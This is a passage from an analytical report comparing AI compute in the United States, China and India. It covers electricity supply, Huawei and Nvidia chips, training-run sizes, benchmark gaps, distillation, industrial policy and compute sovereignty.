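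Forecasts of Chinese data centre demand in 2030 differ by more than a factor of two. The government expects demand to grow by more than 100 TWh a year until then, from 1.6 to about 6 percent of national consumption, according to Dialogue Earth. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie raised its 2030 forecast from 479 TWh, in *Powering China's data centres*, to 774 TWh, according to IET's *China data centres to use nearly three times UK total electricity*. Rystad Energy expects only 2.3 percent of consumption, or about 290 TWh, in *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*. Rystad also starts from a lower figure for 2025, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as a data centre. Even on the government's forecast, data centres would account for about a fifth of the growth in Chinese electricity use, compared with half in the United States.

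### Can cheap power make up for weaker chips?

Some Chinese officials and economists hope that more electricity can offset American chip controls. Lin Boqiang of Xiamen University told *China Daily* that the growth in electricity supply is meant to do this. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres, but only if they used Chinese chips. The discount lowered the price to about 0.4 yuan (6 cents) per kilowatt-hour.

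The Horinger campus illustrates how much extra power use the discount has to cover. Cottier and Bye's estimates imply 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent there, while Abilene's GB200s need about 0.8. The table applies both figures to the 10^26 FLOP training run, which takes 70 million H100-hours.

| | Nvidia GB200 in Texas | Huawei Ascend 910C in Inner Mongolia |
|---|---|---|
| Power per H100-equivalent | 0.8 kilowatts | 2.1 kilowatts |
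| Electricity for the run | 56 million kilowatt-hours | 147 million kilowatt-hours |
| Price per kilowatt-hour | 9 cents | 6 cents |
| Electricity bill | $5 million | $9 million |

Huawei's chips use about 2.6 times as much electricity for the same peak computing power, so the Chinese price would have to fall to about 3.4 cents for the electricity bills to be equal. The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, but the specifications of Huawei's CloudMatrix system also imply a ratio of at least two. The *Financial Times* put the extra electricity at 30 to 50 percent compared with Nvidia's older H20, which halving the price more than offsets.

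Either electricity bill is small compared with the cost of the chips. At the prices given earlier, 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $1.6 billion as Nvidia B300s and $7.4 billion as Huawei Ascend 950DTs. A year of free electricity for the Huawei cluster would save about $110 million, if the 950DT's power use matches the 910C's. Cheap power helps most with chips a company already owns, because the company can keep running old, inefficient ones that an American operator short of power would replace.

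Chips limit AI data centres in China more than electricity does. All the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 would need about 1.8 gigawatts, or 16 TWh a year, while China's electricity use grows by about 520 TWh a year. OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap" between the United States and China, but extra electricity is of little use to a developer that can't get the chips.

Electricity could limit China's AI data centres nationally only if chip production grew many times over. A very generous forecast puts production in 2030 at 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. At today's efficiency, running that year's chips would take 220 to 330 TWh a year, about half of a year's growth in national supply. More efficient chips would need less. A shortage is more likely around Shanghai or Beijing than in the country as a whole.

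### India: solar power and indebted distributors

India had 267 gigawatts of non-fossil generating capacity in December 2025, most of it solar, and aims to reach 500 gigawatts by 2030, according to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*. But data centres also need power at night. To supply 100 megawatts continuously from solar, a developer would need about 450 megawatts of panels and enough batteries to last until morning. In practice, most sites draw on the grid after dark, when coal supplies much of the power.

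Long transmission lines between states typically take 30 to 36 months to build, and disputes over land can add years. Solar farms are often ready sooner, so some have had to cut their output because they lacked a line. By late 2025 the government had awarded more than 40 gigawatts of renewable projects that had no buyer for their electricity.

In India, generators usually sell their power to state-owned distributors, which sell it to farmers and many households for less than it costs. The distributors recover part of the difference by charging industry more, but by March 2024 they had accumulated losses of about 7 trillion rupees ($77 billion). Distributors with such losses pay generators late and put off work on local lines. Together they reported a small profit for the following year, so their finances may be improving.

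India's electricity supply is also less reliable than a data centre needs. Indian cities had power for an average of 23.4 hours a day in the year to March 2025, according to the power ministry. That leaves about 220 hours a year without it, while a common industry standard allows less than two hours of downtime. Large sites have fewer power cuts because they connect directly to high-voltage lines, but they still need a lot of backup power.

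Large customers can avoid much of this by bypassing the distributor. Under open access rules, they can buy directly from a generator and pay to use the lines. They can also build their own plants, as Reliance is doing, or pay for new lines, as Google has agreed to do. These arrangements suit companies with plenty of capital but do little for a small Indian cloud firm.

Water is a local problem that a developer can partly solve by using more electricity. At a typical rate of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a one-gigawatt site cooled by evaporation would use about 43 million litres a day, more than half of Visakhapatnam's existing water shortfall. Air cooling avoids this water use but takes more power in a hot climate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site in a hot climate would cost about $60 million more over its life than one in Finland, roughly a ninth of the cost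 of a year's delay.

A lack of money and customers limits Indian compute more than power or chips do. A company that has money and customers is limited more by power than by chips, because it can import chips for its own use without an American licence but may wait years for a working site. The American company Colt took six years to open a 100-megawatt data centre in Mumbai after buying the land. India should have enough electricity nationally in 2030, because 10 gigawatts of data centres would equal only 4 percent of its 2024 peak demand. It is less certain that particular sites will have adequate power lines. Chips could become the tighter limit much sooner if the United States began requiring a licence to export them to India.

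## What have developers in each country been able to train?

Developers in the United States, China and India have all trained large language models from scratch, but with very different amounts of compute. The largest American training run with a public estimate, for Grok 4, used about 20 times as much compute as the largest known Chinese run and almost 700 times as much as the largest known Indian one. The gap between American and Chinese models' test scores is much smaller than the gap in compute.

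### Counting models and sizing runs

Counting models hides most of the difference in scale. Stanford's AI Index counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones in its 2026 edition, according to Caixin Global (2026). Epoch AI also keeps a list of large models, but a training run needs only 10^23 FLOP to qualify, which costs a few hundred thousand dollars, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*. Training compute is a better measure of scale, and the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated total in Epoch AI's database of notable models, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*.

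The table lists some of the largest training runs. The American figures are from Epoch AI, which labels them speculative. The others are calculated as six operations per active parameter per training token.

| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI, United States | July 2025 | – | – | 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, United States | August 2025 | – | – | 6.6 × 10^25 |
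| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 35 trillion (assumed) | about 2.4 × 10^25 |
| LongCat 2.0 | Meituan, China | June 2026 | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | over 35 trillion | about 1.0 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, China | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam, India | early 2026 | 105 billion (10 billion) | 12 trillion | 7 × 10^23 |

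Kimi K3's training compute estimate is the least certain of the Chinese ones, because Moonshot hasn't published the number of training tokens. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) assumes 35 trillion, the number used for LongCat. If Moonshot used only 15.5 trillion, the number *Kimi K2* (2025) reports for that earlier model, training K3 took about 10^25 FLOP.

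Comparing Chinese models with Grok 4 also overstates the usual gap between American and Chinese training runs. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that many current American runs are at most four to ten times the size of those behind Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. The table compares the best Chinese open-weight model with the best American model on four dates in 2026.

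| Date | Best Chinese open-weight model | Best American model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Kimi K2.6, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 | 6 |
| July | Kimi K3, 57 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 3 |
| September (harder tests) | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | 9 |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46–47 | about 58 | 11–12 |

The April scores are from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the September scores are from one of the company's posts, which The Code archived. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported the December gap.

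The gap widened after July partly because the test changed. Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 by three points on the old version and by six on the new one, where Fable 5 scored 50. New American models widened the gap by another three points by September.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced on 23 October, roughly matches the 47 points that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, already on sale in mid-July, scored on the Artificial Analysis index. It scores below Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. On this index, Moonshot was about three months behind OpenAI and more than four months behind Anthropic.

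Other estimates of the lag range from three months to more than a year. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. For early 2026, it put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), estimates that V4-Pro trailed the frontier by three to six months in reasoning. The US government's AI testing centre put V4-Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

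The government centre used some private tests, while DeepSeek relied largely on public ones. A developer can prepare a model for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar work. A developer also chooses which results to publish. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot selected, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, as scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

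Gaps stated in percentages are harder to use. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, and Caixin Global reported 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index. If Stanford's figure comes from ratings based on blind votes by users, as in earlier editions, it amounts to about 40 points on a scale where the best models score around 1,500, and users would prefer the American model in about 56 percent of votes. Such votes are a poor guide to performance on long, difficult tasks, where a few extra failures can make a model useless.

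Some of the largest gaps are between companies rather than countries. On a hard coding test in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6 percent and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1 percent, even though Google has far more compute than Moonshot.

### How DeepSeek and Moonshot save compute

All the Chinese models in the first table are mixture-of-experts models. An ordinary language model uses every parameter to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of each layer into separate blocks, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The router learns which experts to pick as the rest of the model is trained.

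Most layers of Kimi K3 have 896 of these experts, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Each token uses 16 of them, plus two shared experts that every token uses. Across the whole network, 3.7 percent of the parameters are active at a time. The model therefore needs about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 104 billion parameters, but can store far more. If all of LongCat's parameters had been active, training it would have taken 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about two thirds of Grok 4's total.

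This design reduces the arithmetic needed but not the memory. The chips must still hold all 2.8 trillion parameters, and each token has to travel to whichever chips hold its experts. Reducing arithmetic helps a developer short of processing power, but Huawei's systems are also weak in memory and in links between chips. American developers use mixture-of-experts models too, so the design doesn't give China a lasting advantage.

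DeepSeek also reduced the computation and memory needed for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. In ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek-V4 merges its stored records of neighbouring tokens. Some layers then use only the most relevant merged records, while others merge many more tokens and use all the resulting records. At a length of one million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27 percent as much arithmetic per token and 10 percent as much memory for these records as DeepSeek's previous model, although it has more active parameters.

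At 40 percent utilisation, V4-Pro's pretraining would take about 7 million H100-hours, or $16 million at the contract price used earlier. V4-Flash, a smaller version with 13 billion active parameters, was trained on 32 trillion tokens and took about a quarter as much compute. DeepSeek trains with 8-bit numbers, which could lower the cost of both models. It also changed how it adjusts the parameters after each training step, so that the model learns faster.

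Moonshot made similar savings in compute with Kimi K3. Of the model's 93 layers, 69 use a form of attention that needs less compute, with the amount growing in proportion to the length of the text. Moonshot also changed how each layer receives the results of earlier ones. In the company's own experiments, a model with this change needed 20 percent less training compute to match a standard one.

But efficiency explains only part of K3's improvement. Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so Moonshot used three to eight times as much compute for K3 a year later. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips rented outside China played a vital role.

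### Running a model on Huawei chips and training one on them

Huawei's chips compare much worse with Nvidia's in training than in inference. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Huawei chips in inference, and of eight to ten in training a frontier model. A model that runs on Huawei chips therefore doesn't prove that China no longer needs Nvidia for AI, though news reports often treat it as proof.

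TNW's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* described DeepSeek's V4-Pro as trained with Huawei chips. Reuters had reported that DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the training, but Huawei didn't specify which stage. It may have been reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating trial answers and so suits Huawei's chips much better than pretraining does.

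In July 2026, a leaked transcript recorded DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, telling investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that this is enough to serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of the work after pretraining. If the chips were all Ascend 910Cs running at 30 percent utilisation, they could also have pretrained V4-Pro in about a month. DeepSeek may therefore have had enough chips to pretrain on Huawei hardware, but no public evidence shows that it did. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

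Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained all of LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham checked whether this was possible. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an 80-gigabyte Nvidia H800. That rules out Huawei's newer chips and suggests Meituan used the older Ascend 910B or something similar. 50,000 of those chips would take about 33 days to train the model, at 30 percent utilisation and allowing for breakdowns.

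The claim is therefore plausible, and Meituan's technical details are consistent. The company said that it never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model, which would be impressive on so many chips. But it hasn't disclosed the length of the run, the utilisation or the failure rate, and nobody outside the company has confirmed its account. The chips may also be "domestic" only in design, because TSMC made millions of Ascend dies for front companies in 2023 and 2024. LongCat's test results are close to those of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, so the run doesn't show that Chinese chips can produce a model at the frontier.

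A training run as large as Kimi K3's would be harder but not impossible. It would take 50,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DTs about 49 days (range 33 to 146), while 50,000 GB300s could in theory finish in five. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think such a programme, including experiments, would need 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's new chips for much of a year. Before Chinese memory production was delayed, Epoch AI expected Huawei to make 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, and the upper figure is almost a third of that.

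### What India's supported teams have released

At least four teams supported by the IndiaAI Mission had released models by August 2026, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Sarvam released language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, BharatGen released multilingual models, Gnani AI released a speech-to-speech model, and Avataar AI released a model that generates video.

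Sarvam says it trained both of its language models from scratch in India, on chips from the IndiaAI Mission. Like the Chinese models, they use a mixture of experts. The company says the larger one has about 10 billion active parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens. Those figures imply roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, about a fourteenth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

BharatGen's largest language model has 17 billion parameters. Even if every parameter were used for every token and BharatGen had as much training data as DeepSeek, training it would have taken only 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure is probably much lower, because the model is also a mixture of experts.

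Neither company's models compete with frontier models. The five strongest open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026 were all Chinese, and the fifth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 36. Any Indian open-weight model on it would therefore have scored below 36, at least 17 points behind the American leaders.

Sarvam compared its larger model with open models of similar size, including gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. On Epoch AI's capability index, gpt-oss-120b is about 19 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, the best American model listed in spring 2026, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year. If Sarvam's model is as good as gpt-oss-120b, it was roughly 16 months behind the best American model. This estimate may undervalue Sarvam's model for Indian users, because such indexes give little weight to Indian languages.

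### Learning from a stronger model

A developer short of compute can partly make up for it by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In reinforcement learning, a model may need thousands of attempts to find a good solution. Distillation takes much less compute because the stronger model's developer has already done that search.

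Companies also distil their own models. To build V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate all of them. The single model generated its own answers, and DeepSeek adjusted it to bring its probabilities for each token closer to those of the specialists. Outsiders usually can't do this with a closed American model, because customers receive the text but not the token probabilities.

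Distillation doesn't replace pretraining, since a weak model can't learn much from answers that are too advanced for it. The student model also tends to be less capable than its teacher. American companies forbid customers to distil their closed models, while many open-weight licences allow distillation. US officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models to build Kimi K3, and have warned that companies that covertly distil models on an industrial scale could face sanctions.

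Since September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have policed distillation much more aggressively, according to Parekh's summary of The Information's report. Chinese researchers say the companies' newest models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text, which could later show that another model was trained on it. They also say the companies give weaker answers to suspicious accounts, which would spoil the training data without alerting whoever was collecting it.

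In internal discussions in October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could grow to nine months, from three to six, if distillation became impossible. Outsiders can't see the reasoning behind this estimate, and Chinese developers could still pay people to write training data instead. But the researchers are well placed to know how much they depend on American models. If they are right, Chinese models depend partly on the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic used for their own models.

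### Starting from an open-weight model

Building on an open-weight model saves even more compute than distillation, because another developer has already done the pretraining. In May 2025 Sarvam released Sarvam-M, made by further training a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Such a model can be useful, but it is weak evidence that a company could train one from scratch.

Training Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on another 100 billion tokens of Indian-language text would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 13,000 H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation. An Indian start-up would pay about $14,000 for this at the subsidised Indian price. The average ordinary IndiaAI grant is 39,000 hours, three times what the training would require, but the start-up would also need enough linked chips to hold the model's trillion parameters.

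A model adapted from an open-weight model keeps most of the original's weaknesses, and a small amount of extra training can't give it abilities that need much more compute. Its owner also depends on the original's developer to release the next version. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an Indian company that uses them to avoid relying on American developers relies on Chinese developers instead.

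### Does compute decide capability?

Chinese developers have come within months of the frontier with about a tenth of the compute of their American counterparts, which seems to show that compute matters less than American policymakers assume. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's capability index than Grok 3, which took almost 90 times as much. R1 had an advantage in that comparison because it reasons at length before answering, and the tested version of Grok 3 did not. But Alibaba's Qwen3, a reasoning model from July 2025, came within about two points of Grok 4 with a hundredth of the compute. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute.

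The size of the final run is therefore a poor guide to which of two models from the same year is better. Compute matters more over several years, because frontier models improve as runs grow. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 17 months behind. Chinese developers are much closer than that. But the relevant ratio may be between individual companies, which Parrack puts at only 3.5. That ratio implies a lag of nine months, slightly more than the eight that the US government's testers found for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

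Those who think compute is decisive also reply that the final training run shows only part of compute's effect, because it may take a fifth or less of a programme's compute. Developers with more chips can also run more experiments at once, and larger ones. Others can copy the methods that work from papers, departing staff or the models themselves, without repeating the failed experiments. A company that relies on copying can stay close to the frontier but can't easily lead.

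The shortage of computing power is clearest when Chinese companies try to serve users. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked compute, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. K3 came second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work, but it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $4 for K2.6 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

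Evidence from later models is only starting to appear. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same total and active parameter counts as K3, so Moonshot improved it without building a larger model. That would make sense for a company short of training chips, but American developers also release improved versions of the same size. The widening gap on the Artificial Analysis index since September also fits the reply. But the gap began to widen before the November rule on remote access, so older shortages or the limits on distillation are likelier causes than that rule.

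In India, by contrast, Sarvam had more compute than its models seem to have needed. Its 4,096 H100s could have finished the larger model's pretraining in under a week at 40 percent utilisation. Over the full six months, they could have performed more than twice as many operations as DeepSeek needed to pretrain V4-Pro. Experiments, reinforcement learning and the smaller model must have used some of that time, and some chips may have arrived late. Even so, the number of GPU-hours in the grant doesn't explain why Sarvam's largest model is so much smaller than DeepSeek's.

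## Do state capacity, chip supply or capital explain the differences?

The United States is far ahead of China in the size of its largest known training runs, and China is far ahead of India. At least four explanations are possible, and each predicts how the three countries would rank.

| Explanation | Claim to test | Predicted order |
|---|---|---|
| State capacity | Developers get more compute where the government is better at carrying out its plans | China, United States, India |
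| Chip supply | Developers get more compute where domestic companies design and make more of the chips | United States, China, India |
| Capital and demand | Developers get more compute where investors and customers pay more for AI | United States, China, India |
| Permission | Developers get more compute where US export rules allow more chips | United States, India, China |

Ranking the three countries by state capacity is debatable, but China comes first here because it builds power plants and transmission lines fastest. Chip supply and capital both predict the actual order of access to computing power, but this is weak evidence because three countries can be ranked in only six ways. With four explanations made up at random, there would be about an even chance that at least one predicted the right order.

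Prices and idle equipment help to show what developers are short of, because they will pay a lot for what is scarce and leave any surplus unused. In China, H200 prices roughly tripled in a year while data centres with less suitable chips stood idle. Most of the chips in India's public pool were unused, and American developers were short of sites with power. Developers in the three countries therefore seem to be short of different things, so a single explanation is unlikely to fit all of them.

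### What can a capable state do?

The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory, for example by taxing people's income at source. Roman emperors had great despotic power but limited infrastructural power, while the reverse is true of modern democracies. State capacity, as defined earlier, is close to infrastructural power.

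The Chinese government has a lot of both despotic and infrastructural power. It used despotic power when it privately told companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, and it uses infrastructural power to build transmission lines across the country. But infrastructural power works within a state's own territory, and ASML makes its lithography machines, which are used to produce advanced chips, in the Netherlands. State capacity can therefore explain why China has electricity and buildings ready for AI chips, but not why it lacks the chips.

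Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) credits China with the structural advantages of a protected home market and vast production capacity. Both should help Huawei sell whatever it can make. They help less with high-bandwidth memory, where the main problem is low yields.

American export controls are unusual because they reach far beyond American territory. BIS can enforce them abroad with a small staff because TSMC, Nvidia and the cloud companies do much of the checking. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* argues that infrastructural power also gives companies ways to contest the state's projects. The Megaspeed case may be an example. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department reportedly paused its investigation of the company after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department added Megaspeed to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026,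 after the matter had become a scandal.

*Embedded Autonomy* (Evans, 1995) examines how officials dealt with companies in the computer industries of Brazil, India and South Korea in the 1970s and 1980s. Evans argued that officials in successful governments are both autonomous and embedded. They are autonomous because they win their posts on merit, have long careers and share a sense of purpose, so no company can easily capture them. They are embedded in that they talk constantly with industry and revise their plans as they learn. Officials who lack these ties don't know what companies need, and those who have ties but no autonomy end up serving particular companies.

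South Korea came close to this ideal, while India was an intermediate case. India used much of its limited administrative capacity to enforce restrictive rules and run state-owned computer makers. South Korea did more to help private companies enter new industries and then push them to keep up with foreign competitors.

The IndiaAI Mission is closer to the Korean approach, because private companies own the chips and develop the models. But it has had trouble with a coordination failure, in which two investments would each pay off only if somebody also made the other. Cloud companies hesitate to install thousands of linked chips without customers for them, and developers can't plan large models without the chips. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) point out in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* that a government guarantee can solve this problem, and may cost nothing if the investments prove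 profitable. India's plan to buy five years of GPU time is such a guarantee, but it would be expensive if customers don't appear.

Juhász and colleagues also argue that industrial policy can work even if officials can't pick winners. Some failures are normal, but the government must be able to stop supporting companies that fail. The US government lost money on a loan guarantee to Solyndra, a solar company, but a similar one helped Tesla survive. China's record is mixed by this standard. HSMC closed, but 15 chip designers still compete for SMIC's best production lines. A study of Chinese shipbuilding that they review found that subsidies for production and investment were fairly effective, while subsidies for new companies were wasteful. If chips are similar, Chinese cities that each support their own chip designer are probably wasting money.

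### Chips or money?

American companies have far more money for AI than Chinese ones, but the size of the difference depends on what one counts. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to Stanford's AI Index as quoted by the website *US vs China*. These figures leave out most of what companies such as Google and Alibaba spend from their own revenue. Rhodium's broader estimates of infrastructure investment in 2026, given earlier, imply a ratio of about 6 to 1.

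The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about eight times as much compute as China. Even if Chinese companies could buy the same chips as American companies at the same prices, their current spending would buy only about a sixth as much new compute. On these rough numbers, capital accounts for more of the gap than chip controls do.

Export controls also hold down Chinese spending. A company that can't get chips has no reason to build a data centre for them, and investors are less willing to back a developer that can't train its next model. Chinese internet companies placed large orders for weaker Nvidia graphics cards, which suggests that they could find more money for better chips. In written testimony for a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan named access to both large-scale compute and capital as constraints on Chinese AI. The evidence fits this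 view, with chips a slightly tighter limit than capital in 2026.

Weak demand explains India's position better than chip supply or capital does. Indian companies can import chips without an American licence, and some, such as TCS, could pay for frontier training runs but see little prospect of earning the money back.

Private investors paid for most of the American build-out, but their money bought so much computing power because American companies design the best chips and need no export licence to buy them. Chinese investors with the same amount of money could not have built the data centre in Abilene, Texas.

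### Where is the chip, who owns it and who designed it?

Governments often respond to dependence on American companies by seeking "compute sovereignty". Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), divide this into three questions: how much AI compute is in a country, where the data centres' owners are from, and where the chip vendors are from. They studied nine cloud providers that together hold about 70 percent of the global market.

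Their method comes from an earlier census of public cloud sites, which sorted countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training, "Compute South" countries host only chips suited to inference, and "Compute Desert" countries host neither. The census covered only chips that the public can rent, so it would miss a private site such as the one Reliance is building for Meta. The grouping also does not account for who owns the chips. The table applies the three questions to sites described earlier.

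| Site | Territory | Owner | Chip designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | United States | United States | United States |
| Horinger | China | China | China |
| Reliance's own site at Jamnagar | India | India | United States |
| Microsoft's Hyderabad centre | India | United States | United States |
| Oracle's cluster used by ByteDance | Southeast Asia | United States | United States |

The US government has some control over every site in the table except Horinger, because its rules apply to American chips wherever they are. This control is mostly over future deliveries.

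A country can buy a good deal of local control without changing where its chips come from. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all sell products for this purpose, and that these products often rearrange a customer's dependence on foreign suppliers. Brookings (2026) considers full independence impractical and recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps what it depends on and spreads its purchases among several suppliers. Spreading purchases is difficult for AI chips because the world's AI infrastructure runs almost entirely on one company's chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

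### The United Arab Emirates: money without a chip industry

The United Arab Emirates has large state-owned investment funds but makes no AI chips and has only about 11 million people. In 2023 an institute funded by Abu Dhabi's government released Falcon 180B, a language model with 180 billion parameters. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s rented from Amazon. Training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Sarvam's largest model, which was released more than two years later. Sarvam had access to the same number of chips, and its chips were newer. A country with money could therefore train a large model without a chip industry, at least while it could rent the chips.

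The Emirates needed the US government's permission to own chips. In May 2025 the two countries announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Six months later the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 GB300s to G42, the Emirati company behind the campus. That single licence offered G42 as much compute as about 85,000 H100s, slightly more than Huawei has at Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites. Horinger depended on more than a decade of Chinese spending on chip factories.

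The Emirati case doesn't fully separate capital from state capacity, because the money belongs to the state and a few officials can commit it quickly. The European Union also has plenty of capital, and most of its members need no American licence, but its AI Gigafactories plan has been slow to start. Together the two cases suggest that a government needs both money and the ability to commit it, though they don't show which matters more.

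### If the United States sold China any chip it wanted

No published estimate covers unrestricted sales. The nearest comes from Rhodium Group, which modelled two policies. Under a "transactional" policy, Chinese companies could rent American chips through American hyperscalers. Under a strict policy, the US government would enforce its restrictions on renting and smuggling chips and stop licensing H200s. The table shows how many times as much compute the United States would have in 2030 as all Chinese companies could use under each policy.

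| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

American policy makes a large difference if Chinese factories do badly and a much smaller one if they do well. Likewise, Chinese factories matter most when American policy is strict. Because the effect of each factor depends on the other, it makes little sense to ask what share of the gap each one causes. The United States keeps a lead in all four cases, which fits the evidence that Chinese companies are also short of money.

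Unrestricted chip sales might narrow the gap further, but only if Beijing allowed the imports. H200s were reportedly held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. The permission explanation therefore has to include Chinese rules as well as American ones.

Sales to China also matter to American chipmakers. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimates that they would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year if trade in chips with China stopped completely. Long uses this to argue for fewer controls. But in the same model, mainland Chinese companies would gain only $9 billion of sales, less than South Korean, European, Taiwanese or Japanese companies would. This weakens the claim that controls mainly hand the market to Chinese chipmakers, although the model covers all chips and only one year.

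### If India's subsidy were ten times larger

Ten times the IndiaAI Mission's compute budget would be about $5.1 billion over five years, or $1 billion a year. If the government paid the full tender price, it could rent about 68,000 H100s continuously, or half as many at late-2026 market rates. At a single site, 68,000 H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about six weeks. The money would be enough for an Indian developer to train a model near the frontier.

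A larger budget for the IndiaAI Mission would probably not give India enough computing power for frontier AI under the present system. The Mission has spent little of its existing budget, and it spreads its chips over many users and providers. More money would help if the government committed it to one or two large clusters for several years, which depends on state capacity as much as money.

The benefits might also not last. American research contracts during the Second World War had large effects on local innovation decades later, but a study reviewed by Juhász and colleagues found these effects only in the 5 percent of places that were already the most innovative. Soviet science towns are a more hopeful precedent, because they had lasting effects even though planners built some of them from scratch in thinly populated areas. India has many skilled engineers, so its prospects may depend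 on whether they can find work training large models after the subsidy ends.

India might get more from help tailored to developers' needs. In the United States, customised job training and advice for manufacturers cost about $34,000 per new job, compared with $196,000 for tax incentives. Those figures concern local employment, not AI, but Indian developers have asked for similarly tailored help, such as longer chip leases and money to prepare training data.

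Indian companies may also need the government less as they find foreign partners. Evans found that state protection had made India's computer makers attractive partners for companies such as IBM, and that these alliances then weakened the government's influence over them. Reliance's work with Google and Meta could have the same result.

### If American AI investment collapsed

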